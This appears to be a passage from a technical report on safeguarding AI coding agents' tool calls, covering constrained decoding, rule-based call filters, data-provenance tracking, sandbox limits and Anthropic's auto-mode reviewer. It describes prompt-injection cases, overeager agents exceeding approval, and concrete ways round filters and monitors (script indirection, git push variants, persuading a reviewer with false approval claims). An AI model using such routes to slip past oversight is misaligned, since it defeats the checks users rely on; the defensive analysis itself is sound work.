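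At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The decoder, the program that turns these probabilities into text, picks one token at random in proportion and adds it to the text. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how constrained decoding changes this loop. Before each pick, a *completion engine* tests every token to see whether the text could still satisfy the constraint with that token added. It returns a mask, which is a list with a 1 for each token that passes and a 0 for each that fails. The decoder sets the probability of the failed tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

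*p*′(token) = *p*(token) / total probability of the allowed tokens

Suppose a coding agent has tools for listing branches, deleting them and saving backups. As it starts a call, the model gives "list" a probability of 0.5, "delete" 0.2 and "save" 0.1. The remaining 0.2 goes to tokens that would begin an explanation. The mask removes those tokens, and the probabilities of the three tool names rise to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

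The constraint is usually a grammar, a set of rules for building valid strings. Software turns the grammar into an automaton like the one that tracked the water tank's valve. The automaton's state records, for example, that a bracket is open or that an argument's name must come next.

Reinforcement learning researchers apply the same kind of mask to whole actions, as preemptive shields do. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) showed that an agent can still learn correctly from its rewards when a mask removes invalid actions. Masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents that were instead penalized for each invalid action sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) explains one problem with training without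 a mask. When an agent learns that an action is invalid in one situation, its network also makes that action less likely in situations the agent has not visited, where the action may be valid.

### Top-p and min-p sampling

Many decoders already remove tokens without any rule about what is valid. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set from the top whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the likeliest token's, which is BCQ's relative threshold applied to tokens. This is how the two compare with a rule that bans deletion:

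| Next token | Probability | Top-p, 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 | Rule against deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list | 0.60 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| delete | 0.31 | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| backup | 0.07 | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| archive | 0.02 | Remove | Remove | Keep |

Top-p and min-p are prior-based filters that use the agent's own model as the prior. They remove unlikely tokens that the decoder would occasionally pick by chance. Like other probability thresholds, they allow a bad action to which the agent assigns high probability, and they can remove a careful one, as top-p does here with the backup.

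### How masking distorts the choice

When a mask removes whole actions, the remaining actions keep their relative probabilities. Masking token by token changes these relative probabilities, because the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one.

Suppose the rules let an agent list any branch but delete only branches whose names start with "test". The model begins its call with "delete" 90% of the time, but names a permitted branch in only 1% of those calls. It begins with "list" the other 10% of the time and completes 90% of those calls validly.

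| First word | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share with masking | Share among valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| list | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 10% | 91% |

Both words can lead to a valid call, so the mask allows both and the decoder still picks "delete" 90% of the time. The mask then forces the branch name to start with "test", and the agent deletes a branch the model would almost never have named. The last column shows the result of correct conditioning, which keeps the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid calls. A designer could get this result by letting the model write complete calls and discarding the invalid ones, but this would take about ten attempts per valid call, since only 9.9% of attempts are valid.

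*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect with Mixtral. When asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, the model complied about 90% of the time. The share ending in 1 fell to 30% under a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to output 00000.

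Many systems speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that, with masks, a broad class of these systems produces the same distorted distribution.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues call the task of sampling from the correct distribution grammar-aligned decoding. It requires multiplying each token's probability by a second factor:

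*Q*(token | text) ∝ *P*(token | text) · *c*(text + token)

Here *c* is the probability that the model would finish validly if it continued without a mask. In the branch example, *c* is 0.01 after "delete" and 0.9 after "list". Calculating *c* exactly is usually impossible because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

Their algorithm, ASAp, learns *c* from repeated attempts. It first sets *c* to 1 for every allowed token, which is the same as masking. After each output, it lowers its estimates according to how much probability the mask removed along the way. Once it has produced 00000, for instance, the estimates reflect that starting with 0 almost never leads to a valid string. The estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge to them in the long run.

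ASAp can converge slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs for each test problem. On one programming problem, 1,588 of ASAp's outputs were correct, compared with 12 for masking, but on another only 69 were correct, compared with 363 for masking. On some problems, ASAp barely improved the distribution. An agent usually needs only one tool call at a time, and ASAp's first output is no better than masking's.

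Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, move this work to before deployment. Their method, SHIM, draws 1,000 outputs from the model without a mask. For each token, it records how far through the grammar the text had got and whether the finished output was valid. A small statistical model learns to predict *c* from these records, and the decoder uses its predictions to adjust the masked probabilities. These are averages over 14 grammars for short formulas, with a limit of 100 outputs per grammar for ASAp:

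| Method | KL divergence from the correct distribution | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM was faster than plain masking here, probably because masking sometimes forced the model into long endings. Its results on four database queries were more mixed, and masking was closest to the correct distribution on one. With the full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output. In *AdapTrack* (2025), the decoder instead goes back and tries a different path when the mask has removed a lot of probability.

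Computing the mask can also take time, because a model's tokens do not match the words of a grammar. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that earlier tools either added more than a second per token or needed over 30 minutes to prepare for a new grammar. Their method prepares grammars 17.71 times faster. Faster preparation matters for an action filter whose permitted targets change with every request.

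### Tool-call schemas

Tool calls suit constrained decoding because each tool already has a schema. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples from a tool-call benchmark. Without a constraint, the model wrote prose instead of a call, miscapitalized an argument's name, or called a function that did not exist. A mask built from the schema prevents all three errors. It doesn't ensure that the arguments are right, and some calls that matched the schema still had wrong values, such as a location that differed from the expected one.

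A badly placed mask can also prevent an agent from using its tools at all. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) report this problem in a business system that required the agent's answers in JSON, a standard data format. They tested six openly available models on tasks that needed an outside search. All six used their tools in every session without the JSON requirement and in no session with it, even when the settings made tool use compulsory.

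In the Qwen models, the team traced the problem to the mask, which required the output to begin with a curly bracket, whereas these models begin a tool call with an angle bracket. Further training did not help because the mask blocks the angle bracket no matter how high a probability the model assigns it. Some outputs contained invented search results, which a user could easily mistake for real ones. The team solved the problem by letting the model use its tools first and applying the JSON mask only to the final answer.

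Masks can also affect the decision not to act. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small models questions with ten tools to choose from. For half the questions, none of the tools was suitable and the right answer was "None". The mask allowed the ten tool names and "None", so the models could still decline. These are the results in English, in per cent:

| Model | Declined correctly, no mask | Declined correctly, mask | Right tool, no mask | Right tool, mask |
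|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 77.0 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |

With the mask, the models chose the right tool more often, but they also called tools more often when they should have declined. Part of the change comes from requiring the answer to fit on a single line. The smallest model's score on declining fell by 29.5 points, of which the single-line requirement accounts for 6 and the mask itself for 23.5.

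Lee also examined 698 cases, across both languages in the study, in which adding the mask to a one-line answer changed a wrong answer to a correct "None". In 545 of them, the output without the mask had contained no readable answer. The mask therefore mostly fixed the format and did little to improve the models' judgement. These models are far smaller than those in leading coding agents, which may decline more reliably.

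### Types and the order of actions

Grammars describe form, but some constraints also depend on meaning. For example, a programming language's grammar accepts code that adds a number to a date. An engine with a type checker, which tracks what kind of value each variable holds, can remove the tokens that would lead to this error. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested simple constraints of this kind on answers in *Constrained Decoding*. The mask allowed only whole numbers from 0 to 999 for a contest problem, and only strings of exactly four or eight letters for a word puzzle. In the word puzzles, these limits raised accuracy by up to 17.4%, and did so more consistently than a mask that enforced only the format.

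Robot plans also need rules about order, which temporal logic can express. For example, a robot has to open the dishwasher and be holding a plate before it can put the plate in. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces such rules with two automata. One checks the format token by token. The other treats each finished action, such as "open dishwasher", as a single symbol, and tracks what the robot is holding, which containers are open and how far it has got towards the goal. Small statistical models estimate the chance of a valid ending after each token, which reduces the distortion.

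Combining both sets of rules into one automaton would have taken 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. Keeping them separate reduced this to 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes. The results below cover three sets of simulated household tasks. Each pair gives the figure for the model alone, then the figure with Meta-Ctrl.

| Model and benchmark | Plans that ran to the end | Plans that reached the goal |
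|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Watch-And-Help | 1% → 100% | 0% → 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, VirtualHome | 23.6% → 97.7% | 21.3% → 90.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, BEHAVIOR | 16% → 89% | 10% → 34% |
| gpt-oss-20B, BEHAVIOR | 51% → 90% | 40% → 40% |

On Watch-And-Help, enforcing the format alone left the share of plans that ran to the end at 1%, so the rules about order accounted for nearly all of the increase. In the last row, far more of gpt-oss-20B's plans ran to the end but no more of them reached the goal, which shows that a plan can obey every rule and still be wrong. As with a shield, the guarantee covers only the rules that someone has encoded.

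*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a similar method that works directly on a robot model's action probabilities. The method uses signal temporal logic, which can express rules about measurements and deadlines, such as staying half a metre from a shelf for the next ten seconds. It changes the probabilities only as much as needed to reach a chosen level of compliance.

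### Effects on reasoning

Several studies have found that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in a fixed format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In six openly available models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Letting a model reason freely first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss.

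Three newer commercial models lost nothing on average from the request, and two of them also did well with a JSON mask. The third, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59.4 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, another data format, but only 2.7 points when it was asked for XML without a mask. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) finds that format affects reasoning mainly on tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

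Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking does no harm as long as the prompt stays the same and the constraint permits the correct answer. Their proof is that at each step the decoder divides the probability of an allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens, which is at most 1, so the probability of a permitted answer can never fall. In tests on ten models, masked answers were consistently at least as accurate as unmasked ones.

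This is consistent with the distortion in the branch example. Without a mask, the model writes a valid "list" call 9% of the time and a valid "delete" call 0.9% of the time. Masking raises these figures to 10% for "list" and 90% for "delete". As proved, neither figure falls, but nearly all the attempts that would have been invalid become valid deletions. An unreadable answer on a mathematics test scores zero, the same as a wrong one, but an agent's invalid call usually fails and does nothing, while a valid deletion takes effect.

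### Valid calls that do harm

A valid call may still be harmful or unauthorised, as in the branch-cleaning example. If a deletion tool's schema accepts any name pattern, the mask will allow a pattern that deletes a colleague's unmerged work.

The designer can narrow the schema, for instance by replacing the free pattern with a list of branches that the user has approved. The mask then reliably keeps the agent to approved branches, as long as the list is right. Narrowing the schema is harder for general tools. A tool that runs shell commands typically takes the whole command as one string, and many different commands can perform the same deletion. An agent could also get around a mask that bans delete commands in the shell tool by writing the deletion into a script with one call and running the script with another.

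### Constraining during generation or checking afterwards

Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, argue that giving unsafe actions zero probability during generation is better than checking finished actions. They call later checks fragile because whoever writes them has to anticipate every possible violation. Their alternative defines a set of safe actions, removes everything else and rescales:

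π_safe(*a* | *s*) = π_raw(*a* | *s*) / total probability of the safe actions, for every safe *a*

This doesn't avoid the problem they describe. An action belongs to the safe set if it passes a list of yes-or-no tests, and someone still has to write those tests. If no test covers a violation, both methods allow it.

Cao and colleagues' formula also differs from their implementation. The formula describes correct conditioning, which they rightly say preserves the model's preferences among safe actions, but their software uses a token mask, which does not. In the branch example, the formula makes a "list" call ten times as likely as a "delete" call, while the mask makes "delete" nine times as likely as "list". A filter that checks each finished call and resamples after a failure would match the formula exactly. They report no experiment comparing the two methods.

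Yidou-Weng and colleagues also credit their results to enforcing the rules during generation. On Watch-And-Help, they compare Meta-Ctrl with the same model without constraints and with a mask that enforces only the format. A closer comparison would be to check each finished plan and generate a new one if it fails. But only 1% of the model's own plans ran to the end, so this would take about 100 attempts per working plan, even if every task were equally easy. Constraining generation therefore has an advantage when a model seldom produces valid output and the rules are easy to track as it writes.

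A check on the finished call has some advantages over a mask for preventing harm. The check can use the whole call and look up facts that are not in the text, such as who last changed a branch. It can also stop the agent and record what the agent tried to do. A mask turns the attempt into a permitted call, so people may not notice that the model was going to make a forbidden one. A designer can use a mask to keep the call in the right format and then check the finished call before it runs.

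## Written rules for tool calls

After a model writes a tool call, a program can check it against written rules before running it. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software for cloud computing, describes a working example called Prempti. Prempti intercepts a coding agent's calls and reads details such as the tool's name, the command, the file path and the current folder. It then allows the call, denies it with an explanation, or asks the user. A developer can start with a mode that only logs these verdicts, to see what the agent normally accesses.

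Such rules take little compute and are predictable, but they cover only the cases their author thought of. Researchers have tried to fix this by having language models write the rules, or by basing the rules on more information, such as where a piece of data came from.

### Trigger, condition and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for these rules. Each rule has a trigger, such as an action that the agent is about to take, and one or more conditions that must all hold. It also has a response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a different action or have the language model reconsider. For the branch-cleaning example, a rule in this form might be:

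```
rule @ask_before_deleting_remote_branch
trigger
    Shell
check
    deletes_remote_branch
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Someone has to program the rule's condition. Suppose `deletes_remote_branch` is true when a command contains both `git push` and `--delete`. The rule catches a common way to delete a colleague's branch, however routine the command looks. It misses `git push origin :old-login`, which deletes a branch without using the word "delete". The author could add that form, but the rule would still miss `git push --mirror`, which makes the server's branches match the local ones and so deletes any branch that exists only on the server. An agent might run that command when asked for a backup.

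Published rules have similar gaps. One of Prempti's sample rules blocks commands that feed text straight into a shell, a common way to run malicious code from the internet. The rule matches fragments such as `| bash` and `| sh`. As printed, it misses `| /bin/bash` and blocks `| sha256sum`, a harmless command that computes a checksum, because the name begins with "sh". CNCF also points out that Prempti checks only the call itself. If an agent compiles and runs a program, Prempti checks those two commands but not what the program does.

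When no rule matches a call, AgentSpec allows it, so a gap in the rules can lead to a miss. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks the call, so a gap can lead to a false block. Like the narrowed schema described earlier, a Progent rule could limit a branch-deletion tool to approved names, so the rule's author would not have to list every dangerous call.

### Policies for a single task

A fixed policy has to suit every task. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested two such policies on an agent that handled files and email. With a policy that forbade all changes, the agent completed none of 20 tasks. With one that allowed everything except deletion, it completed 12.2 on average, but the policy did not stop the agent from obeying a planted email that asked it to forward messages about urgent security problems.

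Conseca has a language model write a policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and information the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses, but not the contents of emails, which an attacker could control. An ordinary program then enforces the policy. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the sample policy forbids deletion and lets Alice send messages only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line.

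Each rule comes with an explanation in plain English, but the two can differ. According to the sample rule's explanation, the recipient must be on the company's list, but the rule searches for "@work.com" anywhere in the recipient's address, so it would also accept "eve@work.com.example.net". A user who read only the explanation would not notice the mistake.

Conseca sets its policy before the agent starts, so it works poorly for requests such as "do what my manager's email asks". Progent's language model can propose policy changes while the agent works. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing those actions too.

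Before any change takes effect, a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, checks whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and *A*(*P*′) is the set that the proposed one allows. Reading emails and posting to Slack are new permissions, so this change needs approval. Limiting the Slack messages to the user's own account only removes permissions, so that change takes effect automatically. Suppose one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if the instruction fools the model into proposing a rule that allows this, the solver detects the new permission.

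The agent's permissions therefore never grow without approval, but the first policy may still be wrong. If a user asks the agent to delete old branches, the model has to infer whether that includes remote ones. If the policy it writes includes them, the solver won't flag their deletion, because the policy already permits it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests and careless approvals can lead to policies that allow too much.

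### Rules taken from an organisation's policies

Many organisations already have safety rules in ordinary language. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turns such rules into code. In one test, an agent answers questions from a hospital's databases, and each of three staff roles may see only some of the data. A language model reads the rules, the question and the agent's log, then writes a short program that compares the databases the agent used with those the role may see. The program's output determines whether the answer goes through.

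Code made the checks more exact. In one case, a language model judging the request without code added the diagnosis database to a nurse's permitted list because the question needed it, while GuardAgent's program used the list unchanged. When the rules were put in the hospital agent's own instructions instead, an agent based on GPT-4 answered only 3.2% of the permitted questions correctly.

ShieldAgent, from Chen, Kang and Li (2025), also extracts rules automatically from documents such as company handbooks. A language model translates these rules into temporal logic, the kind of language used earlier for the water tank. For each action, ShieldAgent finds the relevant rules, gathers the facts they depend on and checks them with a program. Some extracted rules are inaccurate or matter little, so each has a weight learned from labelled examples. Because of these weights, an action that breaks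 a single rule isn't always blocked, and ShieldAgent is partly a learned filter.

### Safety results and their limits

The table gives results from each design's own paper. Arrows point from the result without the filter to the result with it. AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacked agents mentioned earlier, tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

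| Design | Who writes the rules | Test | Safety | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | People | Household robot | Hazardous tasks completed, by category: 0–79% → 0% | Safe tasks completed: 58.6% → 54.3% |
| Conseca | A model, for each request | 20 file and email tasks | Blocked the planted request wherever it was inappropriate | Tasks completed: 14.0 → 12.0 |
| Progent | A model, with updates during the task | AgentDojo | Successful attacks: 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
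| GuardAgent with GPT-4 | People, with a model writing the code | 200 web tasks | Stopped 80% of forbidden actions | Blocked no permitted actions |
| ShieldAgent | A model, from policy documents | Recorded web tasks | Identified 90.1% of broken rules | False-block rate of 4.8%; completion not reported |

The tests differ too much for the designs to be ranked. Wang and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's household rules from descriptions of the hazards in the benchmark, so the zeros show only that rules can stop hazards the rule writers already know about.

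Wang and colleagues also report that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe code. By the paper's counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. Excluding two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault it was asked to include raises the share to 91%. The team inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. The code test had no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules wrongly block normal work.

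The experiment behind Progent's 1.0% result automatically approved every new permission, so the result does not depend on Progent's guarantee. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which alone cut successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each new permission, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, so such reviews may be practical. On a second benchmark, the automatic version reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Handwritten rules stopped the remaining attacks, most of which used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones.

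Xiang and colleagues report that GuardAgent never reduced its target agents' performance, whichever language model it used. This fits the results with GPT-4 but not those with Llama 3.1, an open model. GuardAgent's precision and recall with Llama 3.1 imply that it denied about 14 of the 100 permitted web actions.

Chen and colleagues also ran ShieldAgent alongside a working web agent. On GitLab, a site for software projects, the share of completed tasks that followed every policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. ShieldAgent took over 30 seconds per recorded task, whereas evaluating AgentSpec's conditions took about 3 milliseconds.

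Most of these tests used models that are now several generations old, and newer agents may fall for fewer attacks. When Shi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without a filter, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%.

### Tracking where data came from

A rule that checks only the call itself cannot determine whether the user or an attacker chose its arguments. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, records where they came from. It uses two language models, as described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). One reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted text such as emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of information. The software that runs the plan labels every value with its source and who may read it. A policy checks these labels before each tool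 call.

Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, find Bob's email address and send Bob a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add steps to the plan, but might trick the second model into returning the attacker's address. The label shows that the address came from the channel, so a policy can deny the call.

This would help if a stranger's comment led an agent to delete a branch, because the label would show where the branch's name came from. It would not help in the incident Anthropic recorded, where there was no attacker and the agent chose the name pattern itself. Nikolaou and colleagues' scheme treats values that the planning model writes into its plan as trusted.

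Tracking data in CaMeL also lowered task success by several percentage points and used 2.8 times as many tokens, according to results cited in *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026). *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that such methods add too much delay for some agents.

The choice of policy strongly affects how many tasks the agent can still complete. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data in a similar way and can forbid important actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared this policy with a more selective one based on the origin of the data. Without any attack, the agent completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under the selective one. The FIDES policy probably does worse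 because many of these tasks require the agent to read emails or web pages before it acts.

CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits this step, CaMeL may detect the problem only after a long and expensive investigation. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into an automaton and checks every path through it before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. To keep the check manageable, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

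### A firewall tested on 48 attacks

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a filter that searches the text in a tool call's arguments for 22 attack patterns, then applies further rules. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review. For example, if an agent asked to summarise customer feedback sends the database a command that also deletes a table, Aegis stops the call.

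In a test by Yuan and colleagues, Aegis stopped all 48 attacks and falsely flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The team selected the attacks from known techniques. Aegis's patterns target six of the seven attack categories, and the seventh hides attacks inside nested arguments, which Aegis is designed to unpack. The test therefore gives little evidence about new attacks, as the team acknowledges. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, stopping all 48 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 6%, at 95% confidence.

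All six false alarms were ordinary database queries containing "OR", a word that also appears in many database attacks. As with other filters, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools, but an exception that is too broad would also let real attacks through.

### What enforced limits cost coding agents

An operating system can enforce rules on everything an agent runs, including programs the agent wrote itself. This covers the gap that CNCF describes in Prempti. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much such limits hindered 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with three attempts at each. Under the strictest policy, the agents had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders and could reach only approved internet addresses. The agents learned of the limits only through error messages.

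Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run, but the balance varied. These three had the most extreme results:

| Model | Change in success, in percentage points | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 | +21.4% |

Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because they required something it forbade. On the other 82 tasks, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points depending on the agent, and from 72.5% to 65.1% across all agents. In most of the additional failures, the agent reached the time limit or produced a wrong solution.

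The success rate fell mainly on tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy. On 32 such tasks, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, it went from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Before deploying an agent, an organisation could therefore run known solutions under a policy to estimate how much the policy would lower the agent's success rate.

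Agents often spent the extra money working around the restrictions, for example by building a tool from source code when they could not download it. The team read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks, where the median cost had roughly tripled. Such workarounds accounted for almost all of the increase.

The study measured the drawbacks of the limits, not how much harm they prevented. The team also guarded against faulty configuration, because a limit gives no protection if it is switched off or covers the wrong route. Before each run, automated tests attempted forbidden actions directly and through likely bypasses, such as nested shells and raw network addresses. Other tests checked that permitted actions still worked. If a required test failed, the team discarded the environment and started again.

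Filters on tool calls need similar tests. Aegis cannot stop calls that bypass the software it monitors. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its outside tools, but then it doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools.

### Rules and learned filters compared

A fixed rule gives the same verdict whenever the call and the relevant facts are the same. Developers can therefore test it, find the cause of a mistake and correct it without retraining a model. For example, someone who noticed that Prempti's sample rule blocks checksums could quickly fix the rule.

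Exact rules are particularly useful when the harm depends on one detail. A learned detector can easily miss a changed file path, as Zavrak found, but a rule that lists the permitted paths blocks all others. Rules can also take precedence over any decision a language model makes. Progent lets an organisation set permanent rules that task policies cannot override, so a company could forbid deleting its release branch even if a user requests it.

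Rules generalise poorly, however. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from a tenth of the risky examples. The rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining examples, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples o1 had been given. To stop a household robot from pouring dangerously, the model banned all pouring, which would also prevent the robot from watering a plant.

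People make such mistakes too, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing policies by hand as error-prone. New tools and commands also need new rules after deployment. Users who tire of false blocks may add exceptions that are far too broad, such as permission to run any shell command.

Some facts are also unavailable when the author writes the rule. In a position paper, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the user's intent, the state of the environment and the course of an action become known at different times. In their view, a single filter that combined several of these checks would still contain the separate layers they recommend. In the branch example, a rule can query the server just before a deletion to see whether the branch has unmerged work. But it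 can't look up whether the user meant "clean up old branches" to include a colleague's branches. A filter can judge that only by interpreting the request.

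## Language models that review a coding agent's actions

Developers of coding agents have added a second language model, called a reviewer, to interpret the agent's requests. Written rules settle the simple cases, and the reviewer approves or denies the rest in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one such system as a preview on 24 March 2026. OpenAI released another, Auto-review, for its Codex agent in April.

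### A prior that returns a verdict

A reviewer is a prior only in a loose sense. The priors in earlier sections give the probability that a sensible agent would take an action. A reviewer uses learned expectations to judge whether the user would accept the action, and returns only "allow" or "block". It can therefore approve an unusual but careful backup and block a common deletion that nobody requested. But a probability ratio or KL divergence cannot be calculated from these verdicts, so the guarantees for quantilizers and KL budgets do not apply.

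Asking the reviewer for a probability may not solve this. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study by Kudum and colleagues of language models that review code. Telling the models the consequences of mistakes shifted their stated probabilities of failure by up to 9.6 percentage points, although the code and the evidence stayed the same. The stated probabilities evidently included some caution as well as a prediction.

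### Which actions reach the reviewer in auto mode

Claude Code checks each tool call in a fixed order, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

1. If the user has written a rule that allows the call, denies it or requires a prompt, that rule normally decides.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder go ahead. Developers can review such edits afterwards through version control.
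3. All other calls go to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Claude Code makes exceptions for rules and edits that could defeat the reviewer. While auto mode is on, it suspends any allow-rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that permits every Python command. It also sends the reviewer edits to Git's internal records or the agent's own settings, even though these files are often inside the project.

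The reviewer has its own rules, written in ordinary English. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes four levels: rules that block an action whatever the user says, rules that block it by default, listed exceptions to the default blocks, and explicit user requests, which can also override the default blocks. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites history on the server, but "clean up the repo" does not. A company can add an exception such as "deploying to the test system is allowed because it resets every night".

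Rules in English can cover cases that text patterns would miss, but a language model has to interpret them. Anthropic therefore recommends blocking anything that must never happen with an ordinary deny rule, which a program enforces before the reviewer runs. The reviewer also treats "don't push" in the conversation as a ban, but that ban can disappear when the software shortens a long transcript.

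### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had approved something. It withholds tool outputs because they can contain an attacker's instructions. If a file tells the agent to send its passwords to a website, the reviewer never receives the file, but it can still block the upload because the user did not ask for it.

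Anthropic tested two alternatives. Adding the explanations and outputs made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user approved. Leaving out the user's messages along with the explanations and outputs produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Withholding outputs can deprive the reviewer of information it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it. Nor can it determine what a recursive delete command would remove if the target comes from an earlier command's output. Claude Code now blocks such deletions by default until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it. It also runs a Git status check before a command that could discard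 unsaved changes and gives the reviewer the result.

Claude Code ignores reviewer settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise loosen the reviewer's rules. However, the reviewer reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that is often part of the project. Instructions in that file might also loosen the rules, although the reviewer's unconditional blocks would still apply.

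The reviewer is instructed to consider what an action does, however the agent has written it. If the agent saves a script and then runs it, the reviewer is supposed to judge the script's contents. This addresses a gap in rule-based filters such as Prempti, which check the command that starts a program but not the program itself. The reviewer can judge a script only if its contents appear in the tool calls. The contents of a downloaded script would not appear there, so Anthropic has a separate rule against downloading and running code.

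An agent can also delegate work to another agent. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so even a task the real user never wanted would look authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before handing it over. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer checks all of that agent's actions and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

### The two-stage classifier and its errors

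Anthropic calls its reviewer a classifier and runs it in two stages. In the fast first stage, the model is told to block when in doubt and answers with a single token. If it allows the action, the agent proceeds. If it blocks, a slower second stage reads the same material and reasons before giving a final answer. The inputs to the two stages differ only in the last instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

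Anthropic published these results in March 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
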